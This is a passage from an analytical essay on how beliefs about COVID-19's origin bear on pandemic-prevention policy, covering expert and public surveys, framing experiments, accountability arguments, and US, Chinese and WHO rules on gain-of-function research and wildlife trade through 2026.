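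Another reason for caution is that only about 40% of the experts said that clarity about COVID-19's origin would improve understanding of how future pandemics might begin, according to the institute's own summary of the work by Ackerman and colleagues. Many of those who said their views on governance would change therefore did not expect to learn much about future risks. They may have thought that proof of an accident would make reform politically possible, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

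All of these answers are predictions that assume the origin has been settled, but any real finding would probably come with disputed evidence and an angry argument about blame. A virologist who agrees in an anonymous questionnaire that an accident would justify stricter rules might still oppose the particular rules a government proposes for their own laboratory.

### Moving on or continuing to look

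Eighty-three of the experts added general comments. The most common theme was tighter control over the handling of dangerous pathogens (18 people), followed by preventing natural spillover (16) and better surveillance (14), both in places where spillovers are likely and at research facilities. Ten warned that excessive safety rules would discourage research and leave the world less prepared.

Nine experts wanted to move on from the question of COVID-19's origin. Some thought scientists had already answered it, and others thought nobody ever would. Some argued that the origin is irrelevant because governments have to improve prevention of both spillovers and accidents anyway. Eight disagreed and wanted investigators to investigate thoroughly after a pandemic to identify its source.

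This near-tie is a poor guide to the whole sample because it involves only people who chose to raise the subject. When Ackerman and colleagues asked everyone directly, 12% said that no further research on the origin was needed, 37% thought the subject was well studied but wanted some more work, and 51% saw major gaps. A scientist may want more research simply to know the answer, without expecting it to change policy.

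### How far to trust the sample

The most obvious weakness is the low completion rate, because the people who reply to a survey like this are not a random sample. Those with strong opinions about the origin may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to, though many of the 85% who didn't complete it were probably just busy or never read the email. Even a random sample of 168 would leave the 74% figure uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

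Critics also objected to the team's use of personal messages and some referrals from other participants to recruit people. Defenders replied that the team had emailed everyone on long lists from professional societies, then sent personal messages to people who had not answered. Referrals can still bring in groups of colleagues who agree with one another, although the participants' spread across fields and countries reduces that problem.

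Forecasters with no professional stake in the answer gave an estimate similar to the experts'. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes how more than 50 people with strong records in forecasting contests discussed the evidence online from December 2023 and together gave natural spillover a 74% probability. They presumably relied on much of the same published science, so this isn't independent confirmation. But it suggests that the experts' average isn't explained by self-interest, a complaint made about virologists because an accident would bring more regulation of their work. There is no comparable check on the policy answers, and the survey included few biosafety specialists, who might have answered those questions differently.

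The virologist Wain-Hobson pointed out in *Specialist Opinion* that the questionnaire asked experts about their familiarity with eight studies and reports on the origin, one of which was made up. 33% of respondents claimed to be familiar with the fake paper, and another 11% knew none of the eight. Fewer respondents recognised the 2018 research proposal involving the Wuhan institute than recognised the fake paper.

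Claiming to know the fake study is embarrassing, although some people may have confused its title with a real one. Ackerman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in beliefs about the origin between experts who claimed to know it and those who didn't. Wider reading didn't seem to matter either. Experts who knew at least four of the studies gave spillover an average of 76%, and those who knew fewer gave it 78%. But these checks only cover beliefs about the origin, and respondents who were careless about the reading list may also have been careless about the policy questions.

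Wain-Hobson also thought it contradictory for scientists to hold a strong opinion while saying that major gaps remain. I don't think it is, because someone can be 90% sure that the virus came from an animal and have no idea which animal, or where.

### Experiments with the public

The survey asked people to predict their own reactions. In an experiment, researchers can instead tell randomly chosen groups different stories and compare what each group then supports. Three teams did this in spring 2020, but none tested the central question of whether people told of a laboratory accident want different rules for laboratories.

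The closest study is *Framing the Origins of Covid-19* (Bolsen and Palm, 2020), which recruited 1,071 Americans online. Some read a short article saying the virus came naturally from animals, some read one saying it came from a Chinese laboratory, some read both arguments, and a control group read nothing. On a seven-point scale of belief in a laboratory origin, the animal article lowered the average by 0.33 points and the laboratory article raised it by 0.40.

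People who believed more strongly in a laboratory origin were less willing to fund research on animal coronaviruses. Each extra point of belief was associated with 0.22 points less support, again on a seven-point scale. If the belief caused the difference, reading the laboratory story instead of the animal story would lower support by only about 0.16 points (0.73 × 0.22). But researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs, so something else may explain the difference. For example, people who distrust scientists may both suspect a laboratory and dislike paying for research.

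More surprisingly, people who had read the laboratory story rated masks, hand-washing and keeping a distance from other people 0.26 points less necessary than the control group did, although these measures work the same way whatever the origin. So public support for a measure can depend on what people are told about the origin. But the story mentioned biological weapons and a possible deliberate release, so the result doesn't show how people would have reacted to a plain account of an accident.

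*Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* (Shreedhar and Mourato, 2020) tested support for wildlife policies among 1,081 people in Britain. One group read about a Scottish monument. The other groups read that the virus may have come from animals at a Wuhan market, and some also read an explanation of how the destruction of nature makes such spillovers more likely. One of these groups read the full explanation and a mention of President Trump's suggestion that the virus came from a laboratory.

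| Article | Support for a ban on most commercial wildlife trade (out of 5) | Odds of stronger support, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish monument | 3.98 | – |
| Animals | 4.10 | 1.28 times (could be chance) |
| Animals and the destruction of nature | 4.24 | 1.68 times |
| The same, plus the laboratory theory | 4.14 | 1.37 times |

The animal story alone had no clear effect. Support rose when the article explained how people were making spillovers more likely. In a later blog post, Shreedhar and Mourato wrote that mentioning the laboratory theory reduced support, but the drop from 4.24 to 4.14 is small enough to be due to chance. Support for stricter regulation of wildlife trade and farming was already 4.44 in the control group, which left little room for any story to raise it.

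The most recently published of the three used news coverage from Fox News and CNN. Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives and opinion polarization*, found that reading about a laboratory accident raised the probability Americans gave to such an accident from 21% to 33%. The laboratory story had no average effect on their opinions about foreign trade, climate policy or the benefits of science, but it widened the gap between people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states by 0.22 points on trade and 0.33 points on climate, on a five-point scale. Reading about a natural origin increased the share who completely agreed with giving priority to preventing climate change by three percentage points, and the share who completely agreed that science improves our lives by about the same amount.

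In all three experiments, a single article changed beliefs or policy opinions only modestly. Proof of the origin would be much bigger news, so its effects could be larger. Opinion has also shifted since 2020. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (March 2023) reported that only about one in five American adults thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. Belief in a leak had risen ten percentage points among Democrats since late February, to 42%, and was 72% among Republicans.

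### What the polls add

Many Americans believe in a lab leak, but that belief doesn't seem to lead directly to support for tighter research rules. In YouGov's *Policy Support*, 34% supported restricting gain-of-function research that could make pathogens more harmful, 43% opposed restricting it and 22% were not sure. Some people were probably judging the politicians behind the poll's whole list of proposals, which included reopening the prison on Alcatraz. Others may not have known what "gain-of-function" meant. In May 2026, 38% of the 1,060 likely voters in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) said they were very or somewhat familiar with gain-of-function research, and 29% said they were not at all familiar.

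*Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, found that people who believed somebody had deliberately released the virus from a laboratory had less than half the odds of trusting scientists, compared with people who did not. The distrust may have come before the belief. Either way, people who distrust scientists might support stricter laboratory rules but reject the vaccines and health advice that help once a virus escapes.

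Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 in which researchers tell participants that COVID-19 had one origin or the other, then ask about laboratory inspections, virus collecting and wildlife markets together. Researchers could do this fairly easily by asking virologists, biosafety officers and the officials who set budgets to each divide 100 units of money among these measures. The results would show how much the origin would change people's spending choices, which the 2024 survey could not.

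## How do beliefs about the origin shape what governments do?

The earlier budget calculations depended only on how likely each danger is and how cheaply governments can reduce it. But governments also need votes, help from other countries and honest reports from laboratories. The origin of COVID-19 could affect all three even if it didn't change any estimate of risk.

### Acting together after a shock

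Alexander thinks the origin should barely change anyone's estimates of risk, but that it still matters politically. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, he compares a proven laboratory leak to the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Insiders learned little from the accusations because they already knew that abuse was common in Hollywood. But a campaign that had looked hopeless became possible because everyone who wanted to act could now see that others were ready too.

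Suppose 60 of 100 legislators want stricter laboratory rules, but each will campaign for them only if they expect at least 50 others to do the same. If they all expect to be alone, none of them campaigns. Proof that COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident could lead all 60 to expect support, and the rules would pass without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

COVID-19 was a shock however it began, but while its origin is unexplained, legislators can't tell which reform will attract support. Proof of a laboratory accident would help people who want safer laboratories, and proof of a spillover from animals would help those who want safer markets and farms.

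Alexander calls this use of dramatic events "a necessary evil". One problem is that coordination depends on what people believe, so a false story that everyone accepts works as well as a true one. Another is that public attention soon fades, and proof found now would come seven years after the first known cases.

### Accountability

Marietjie Venter, the virologist who chaired SAGO, called finding the origin a moral duty. Chan, the molecular biologist who leans towards a laboratory origin, gave a practical reason in The New York Times in June 2024, arguing that a credible investigation would deter negligence and deceit by showing that people who cause a pandemic can face consequences.

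This argument applies to spillovers too. In Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction*, published in May 2025, Gronvall writes that Chinese officials tried to hide that illegally trafficked animals were at the Huanan market. If officials expect to get away with hiding this, they have less reason to enforce the rules on wildlife.

But the threat of punishment can also encourage a laboratory to hide an accident. Let *F* be the penalty for the accident, *G* the extra penalty for hiding it, and *p* the chance that investigators uncover a hidden accident. A laboratory that cares only about penalties will report the accident if

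*F* < *p*(*F* + *G*)

which means that *G* has to be greater than *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If investigators would uncover one hidden accident in ten, the extra penalty for hiding must be more than nine times the penalty for the accident itself. If they would uncover half, it only has to exceed the penalty for the accident. And if laboratories can report accidents without punishment, as pilots often can, *F* is zero and any penalty for hiding is enough.

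Better investigations therefore give people more reason to be honest, whatever they find. COVID-19 is so far a bad precedent, because nobody has proved how it began and the people who withheld information have mostly faced few consequences.

The US government has acted against some people and institutions without first establishing how the pandemic began. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over laboratory records. *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy* (Etzel, 2026) reports that David Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiracy to defraud the United States. Morens had advised Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious-disease research institute until 2022. According to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records*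 (2026), Morens had plotted to conceal federal records about research on the pandemic's origins. His plea does not show how anyone in Wuhan became infected.

Penalising a foreign government is much harder. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic, but China rejected the judgment. An appeals court had already dismissed Missouri's other claims because foreign governments are largely immune from American lawsuits. Even proof of a laboratory accident might therefore bring no legal penalty for the government responsible.

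### Chait and Douthat

In May 2021 Jonathan Chait, then a columnist at New York magazine, saw no important policy question that depended on how COVID-19 began. Ross Douthat replied in The New York Times that a great deal depended on it. If the virus came from animals, he argued, China's government could claim that it had suffered bad luck and then controlled the virus better than the West. If it came from a laboratory, the pandemic would be more like the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, with victims all over the world. Douthat also thought a proven leak would open a debate about how to enforce safety rules for research abroad, and what to do if nobody could enforce them.

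The comparison between China's reputation and the West's is mainly about foreign policy, so Chait could accept it and still be right about preventing pandemics. Douthat's point about research rules is a better objection, and Chernobyl supports it. Sweden detected the radiation within days, so the Soviet government could not keep the accident secret. Five months later, countries adopted a convention requiring governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. After the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials denied for 13 years, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed only to exchange more information.

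The two accidents differed in other ways, including that Sverdlovsk involved a secret weapons programme, which no government wanted to open to inspection. Still, governments can negotiate a remedy more easily when nobody disputes what went wrong.

### The costs of blame

Accusations can also make governments less willing to cooperate. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origin. The next month, China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and it later restricted Australian wine and other goods. China gave other reasons, but the timing gave other governments reason to fear that asking questions could hurt their trade. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second round of investigation, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

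The missing data might not have become available even if foreign governments had made no accusations. Police in Wuhan were suppressing information from doctors before any foreign government accused a laboratory.

Gronvall argues that if the problem is poor safety in Chinese laboratories, American scientists have a reason to work more closely with Chinese scientists. Joint projects can spread good practice and give outsiders some idea of what a laboratory is doing. But funding a laboratory does not guarantee access to it. The United States helped fund the Wuhan institute's work and still could not obtain its records.

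Blame may also discourage scientists at home. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* reports that prosecutors charged two government virologists in June 2026 with smuggling inactivated mpox samples from the Republic of Congo. Scientists who spoke to the outlet thought any offence was a paperwork matter that had put nobody in danger. The charges concern import documents and statements to border agents, so prosecutors might have brought them whatever the government believed about COVID-19's origin. But one of the accused specialises in finding the sources of outbreaks, and other researchers may now hesitate to bring samples home.

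### Do laboratory-origin theories harm preparedness?

In *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (University of Sydney, 2025), Edward Holmes and three other scientists who study how viruses emerge argue that conspiracy theories about COVID-19's origin have reduced trust in science and helped to justify cuts to American research and public health, the closure of USAID and the US withdrawal from WHO. They accept that a laboratory origin is not in itself a conspiracy theory, but object to claims that officials pressured scientists into favouring a natural origin or rewarded them with grants. They think these claims also distract people from the wildlife trade.

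Gronvall argues that the Trump administration cut research funding partly because Trump and senior officials believe American-funded science caused the pandemic. According to a Senate minority report she cites, the administration effectively removed $2.7 billion from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in the first three months of 2025.

It is hard to tell how much the laboratory theory contributed to the US decisions to leave WHO and close USAID. Trump's January 2025 order to leave WHO cited its handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and the size of American contributions, but did not mention a laboratory. He had also tried to leave in 2020. USAID paid for many things besides virus research, and the administration closed the whole agency. So at least some of these cuts would probably have happened without the laboratory theory.

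Holmes and his colleagues also have a personal interest in the argument, because the theories they criticise often include accusations of misconduct against them over a paper they published in 2020. This does not show that they are wrong about the cuts.

The budget illustration suggests that being wrong about the origin with confidence does more harm than admitting ignorance. Suppose COVID-19 was a spillover, but a government is convinced that it was an accident and divides its 100 units 59 : 41 instead of 68 : 32. It can then expect about 0.003 more pandemics per decade, roughly 16 times the increase if it had admitted ignorance and chosen 66 : 34. The opposite mistake, treating a real accident as a spillover, leads to a slightly larger increase.

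But if the government halved the whole budget, the expected number of pandemics would rise from 0.216 to 0.356 per decade, even if it divided the remaining money perfectly. That increase is nearly 50 times as large as the increase from dividing the full budget wrongly. If distrust of science leads to large cuts, those cuts would do far more harm than moving some money from markets to laboratories.

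People who favour a laboratory origin give a different explanation for the loss of trust. A year before Holmes's article, Chan argued that scientists need to lead the search for the pandemic's cause to regain the public's trust. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says researchers "have not acknowledged the legitimate potential for societal harms" from risky experiments. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said in the US health department's July 2026 press release *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research* that stricter oversight would strengthen public trust.

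Both explanations could be partly right. False accusations can damage trust, and so can scientists who dismiss a reasonable question. But the reply from Chan and Bhattacharya supports more openness and better oversight, not cuts to disease surveillance. Someone who believes in a laboratory accident has just as much reason to want that surveillance.

### American rules before Trump's order

The United States was already considering tighter rules for risky virus research when the pandemic began. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that an expert advisory board began discussing reforms in January 2020, after a decade of debate about gain-of-function research. The board then paused this work so that its members could focus on the pandemic.

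COVID-19 strengthened some critics' view that the rules on virus research should cover more viruses. It killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, but it infected so many that millions died. Regardless of how the pandemic began, a government that reviews only research on viruses with the highest fatality rates would miss that kind of danger.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy on risky pathogen research, partly because of concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy put more experiments under special review, though fewer than a proposal from the previous year would have. Research institutions prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related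 to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump ordered his officials to replace it.

### Executive Order 14292

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292, 2025) required officials to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries with inadequate oversight. It also ended funding in those places for other biological research that could threaten public health or national security. Within the United States, it suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until officials finished a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

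The order mentions COVID-19 once, saying that the pandemic "revealed the risk of such practices", meaning research on pathogens without adequate safeguards. That sentence makes little sense unless research caused the pandemic, or might have. The accompanying fact sheet is more direct, listing COVID-19 and the 1977 influenza among events that accidents or other biosecurity incidents "likely caused".

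The White House had taken the same position a few weeks earlier. In April it replaced the government's COVID-19 website, which had offered health advice and free tests, with its "Lab Leak" page. The page was still in the White House website's menu in 2026.

### The policy of July 2026

Officials missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later.

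It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. The ban applies to research on a biological agent that could seriously harm society, if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The executive order's ban was narrower because it covered only research that would "seek or achieve" such an outcome, not research that merely had a substantial risk of doing so.

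If a project might lead to one of these outcomes, the researcher and their institution must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to avoid them. A new independent board then checks that the project does not fall under the ban, normally within 90 days. Each year, the board may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that the rules did not apply to them. Researchers who get an unexpected dangerous result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

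The policy also prohibits funding for biological research in countries of concern. Before funding research in other countries, agencies must judge whether local oversight is good enough. The ban does not cover privately funded research in the United States, and extending it to do so would require further legislation. However, institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year.

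The policy never mentions COVID-19, and neither does the health department's press release or *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026). They justify the ban by saying that the research endangers people and that its benefits do not outweigh the risks. That argument would be just as strong if the virus had come from a market.

The administration had not changed its mind about the origin, since its intelligence office had referred to the virus's "lab-leak origins" only a month earlier.

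### Scientists' reactions

Scientists disagreed about both the order and the policy, and even supporters of tighter rules had reservations. Lipsitch, who in 2014 had estimated the dangers of influenza experiments, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the order in its statement *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that the order threatened research needed for pandemic preparedness.

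The July 2026 policy did not settle their doubts. In Reardon's (2026) *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. An official of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful research.

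Much of the uncertainty comes from having to predict an experiment's results. Gronvall pointed out in 2025 that researchers often change a gene to learn its function and cannot know beforehand whether the virus will become weaker or stronger. The new policy partly deals with this by requiring review when experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but one reviewer might take that to mean 1% and another 10%. Under the policy, officials should also weigh possible medical benefits, but it does not specify how large a benefit could justify allowing an experiment that otherwise meets the definition of dangerous research.

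The suspended projects show how far the rules can reach. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold and that about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so even proof that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory would be a weak reason to stop most of the tuberculosis research.

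A later American proposal may be more relevant to ordinary accidents. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would replace guidelines written nearly 50 years ago for research with recombinant DNA. The new rules would cover all biohazards, including unaltered viruses, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

### A research network closed and reopened

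Changes in American policy on animal viruses have been even more abrupt. The first Trump administration ended PREDICT in October 2019, shortly before the pandemic. After months of criticism, it started a network of research centres with a similar aim (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration restarts disease research after backlash*, 2020). NIH closed the $82 million network in 2025, calling it "unsafe".

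Suspicion about COVID-19 probably contributed to the network's closure. EcoHealth Alliance had run one of its centres, and Kristian Andersen, one of Holmes's co-authors, had helped lead another. But Safety News' *Pandemic vaccine research canned* notes that the network was also likely to face disruption from new NIH rules on funding foreign partners. NIH did not explain the danger in detail, so nobody outside the government can say how much each reason mattered.

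According to GHTC (2026), a coalition of global health organisations, one of the projects that ended had been helping Liberia, Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Senegal detect threats such as Lassa fever early. When Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026, the network could not help on the ground, according to the WIRED article *These Researchers Would Be in Africa Fighting Ebola*. No one can know how much difference the network would have made.

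Congress then required NIH to spend $18.2 million on the centres, slightly more than the network's original average of $16.4 million a year. In *Congress Forces NIH to Reverse Policy* (2026), Thacker, a journalist who is hostile to the network, blames university lobbyists for the requirement. But the revived network is not allowed to hunt for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers consider incompatible with its mission, according to *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), in SEJ's news digest for environmental journalists.

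The compromise looks like what a careful review might have recommended, since it keeps much of the early detection and drops the riskiest fieldwork. But the government reached it through a closure and a budget fight, and the centres lost about a year of work.

### China's rules

China's government denies that a laboratory accident started the pandemic. It suggested in an April 2025 white paper that investigators should look next at the United States. China's laws nevertheless address both wildlife and laboratories.

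Chinese legislators first considered a draft Biosecurity Law in October 2019, two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. President Xi Jinping called for faster progress in February 2020, and the law took effect in April 2021. It requires laboratories to match their containment level to the pathogen, allows only approved high-level laboratories to do the most dangerous work, and bans selling used laboratory animals on the market. The pandemic sped up the Chinese law but delayed American reforms that were under discussion at about the same time.

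China acted on wildlife even sooner, banning the eating of most land animals in February 2020. Legislators included the ban in the revised Wildlife Protection Law in December 2022 but still allowed people to breed some wild animals for purposes other than food.

Political leaders in China lost their jobs while scientists kept theirs, which Gronvall suggests is a sign that the government privately blames the market. This is weak evidence, because a government that wanted to hide a laboratory accident would also have avoided punishing the scientists in public.

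One of China's theories about the origin seems to have misdirected its efforts. Officials promoted the idea that imported frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan, and customs officers tested frozen imports for it until January 2023. Officials also hoped the testing would prevent new infections from contaminated packaging. But SAGO found no new evidence for the frozen-food theory, and the testing used staff and laboratory capacity that could have gone to hospitals.

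### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, five weeks before SAGO published its findings. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement contains no position on how COVID-19 began.

Its article on prevention covers both dangers. Countries promise to reduce the spread of disease from animals to people, including by identifying risky settings and activities. They also promise to improve laboratory safety and security so that pathogens do not escape by accident. A separate article calls for a One Health approach. Each government can take its own laws and resources into account, and WHO gets no power to inspect laboratories or farms.

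This is roughly what one would expect from countries that disagree about the origin but accept that both dangers exist. They could agree on a list of measures because it does not specify how much each country must spend on them.

The WHO pandemic agreement cannot take effect quickly. When countries adopted it, they still had to negotiate an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, and they aimed to finish the annex by May 2026. The agreement can open for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months from adoption to enter into force, so even on the original timetable the pandemic agreement would probably not be in force by the end of 2026. The United States, which has left WHO, took no part in adopting the agreement.

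### Evidence, belief and opportunity

The table shows which of the possible routes to a pandemic each measure could block.

| Measure | Spillover | Infection during fieldwork | Escape of a natural virus | Escape of an altered virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research | No | No | No | Yes, where the US pays |
| US limits on funding research abroad | No | Yes, where the US pays | Yes, where the US pays | Yes, where the US pays |
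| NIH's draft biosafety policy | No | Unclear | Yes, in NIH-funded laboratories | Yes, in NIH-funded laboratories |
| China's ban on eating wildlife | Yes, apart from fur farms | No | No | No |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The main American ban addresses only one possible origin, the escape of an altered virus, and SAGO found no scientific evidence favouring it. If policy had closely followed the evidence about COVID-19, it would have prioritised natural viruses and everyday laboratory safety.

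The timing also suggests that new evidence had little to do with the order. Between the Biden policy of May 2024 and Trump's order a year later, the CIA shifted, with low confidence, towards a laboratory origin, apparently without new intelligence. The much bigger change was the election of a president who had long believed in a leak. The administration also did not soften its plans after SAGO favoured spillover in June 2025.

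Yet belief in a leak cannot be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration also tightened the rules and the advisory board had started before anyone was arguing about Wuhan. Scientists such as Lipsitch had wanted stricter controls for years. Alexander's account of coordination fits this history fairly well. People who already wanted reform gained public support because of the pandemic and allies in government because of suspicion about Wuhan, and those allies then wrote broader rules than some of the reformers wanted.

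Evidence that a belief about the origin led a government to adopt a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good, because true and mistaken beliefs can each lead to sensible or harmful rules.
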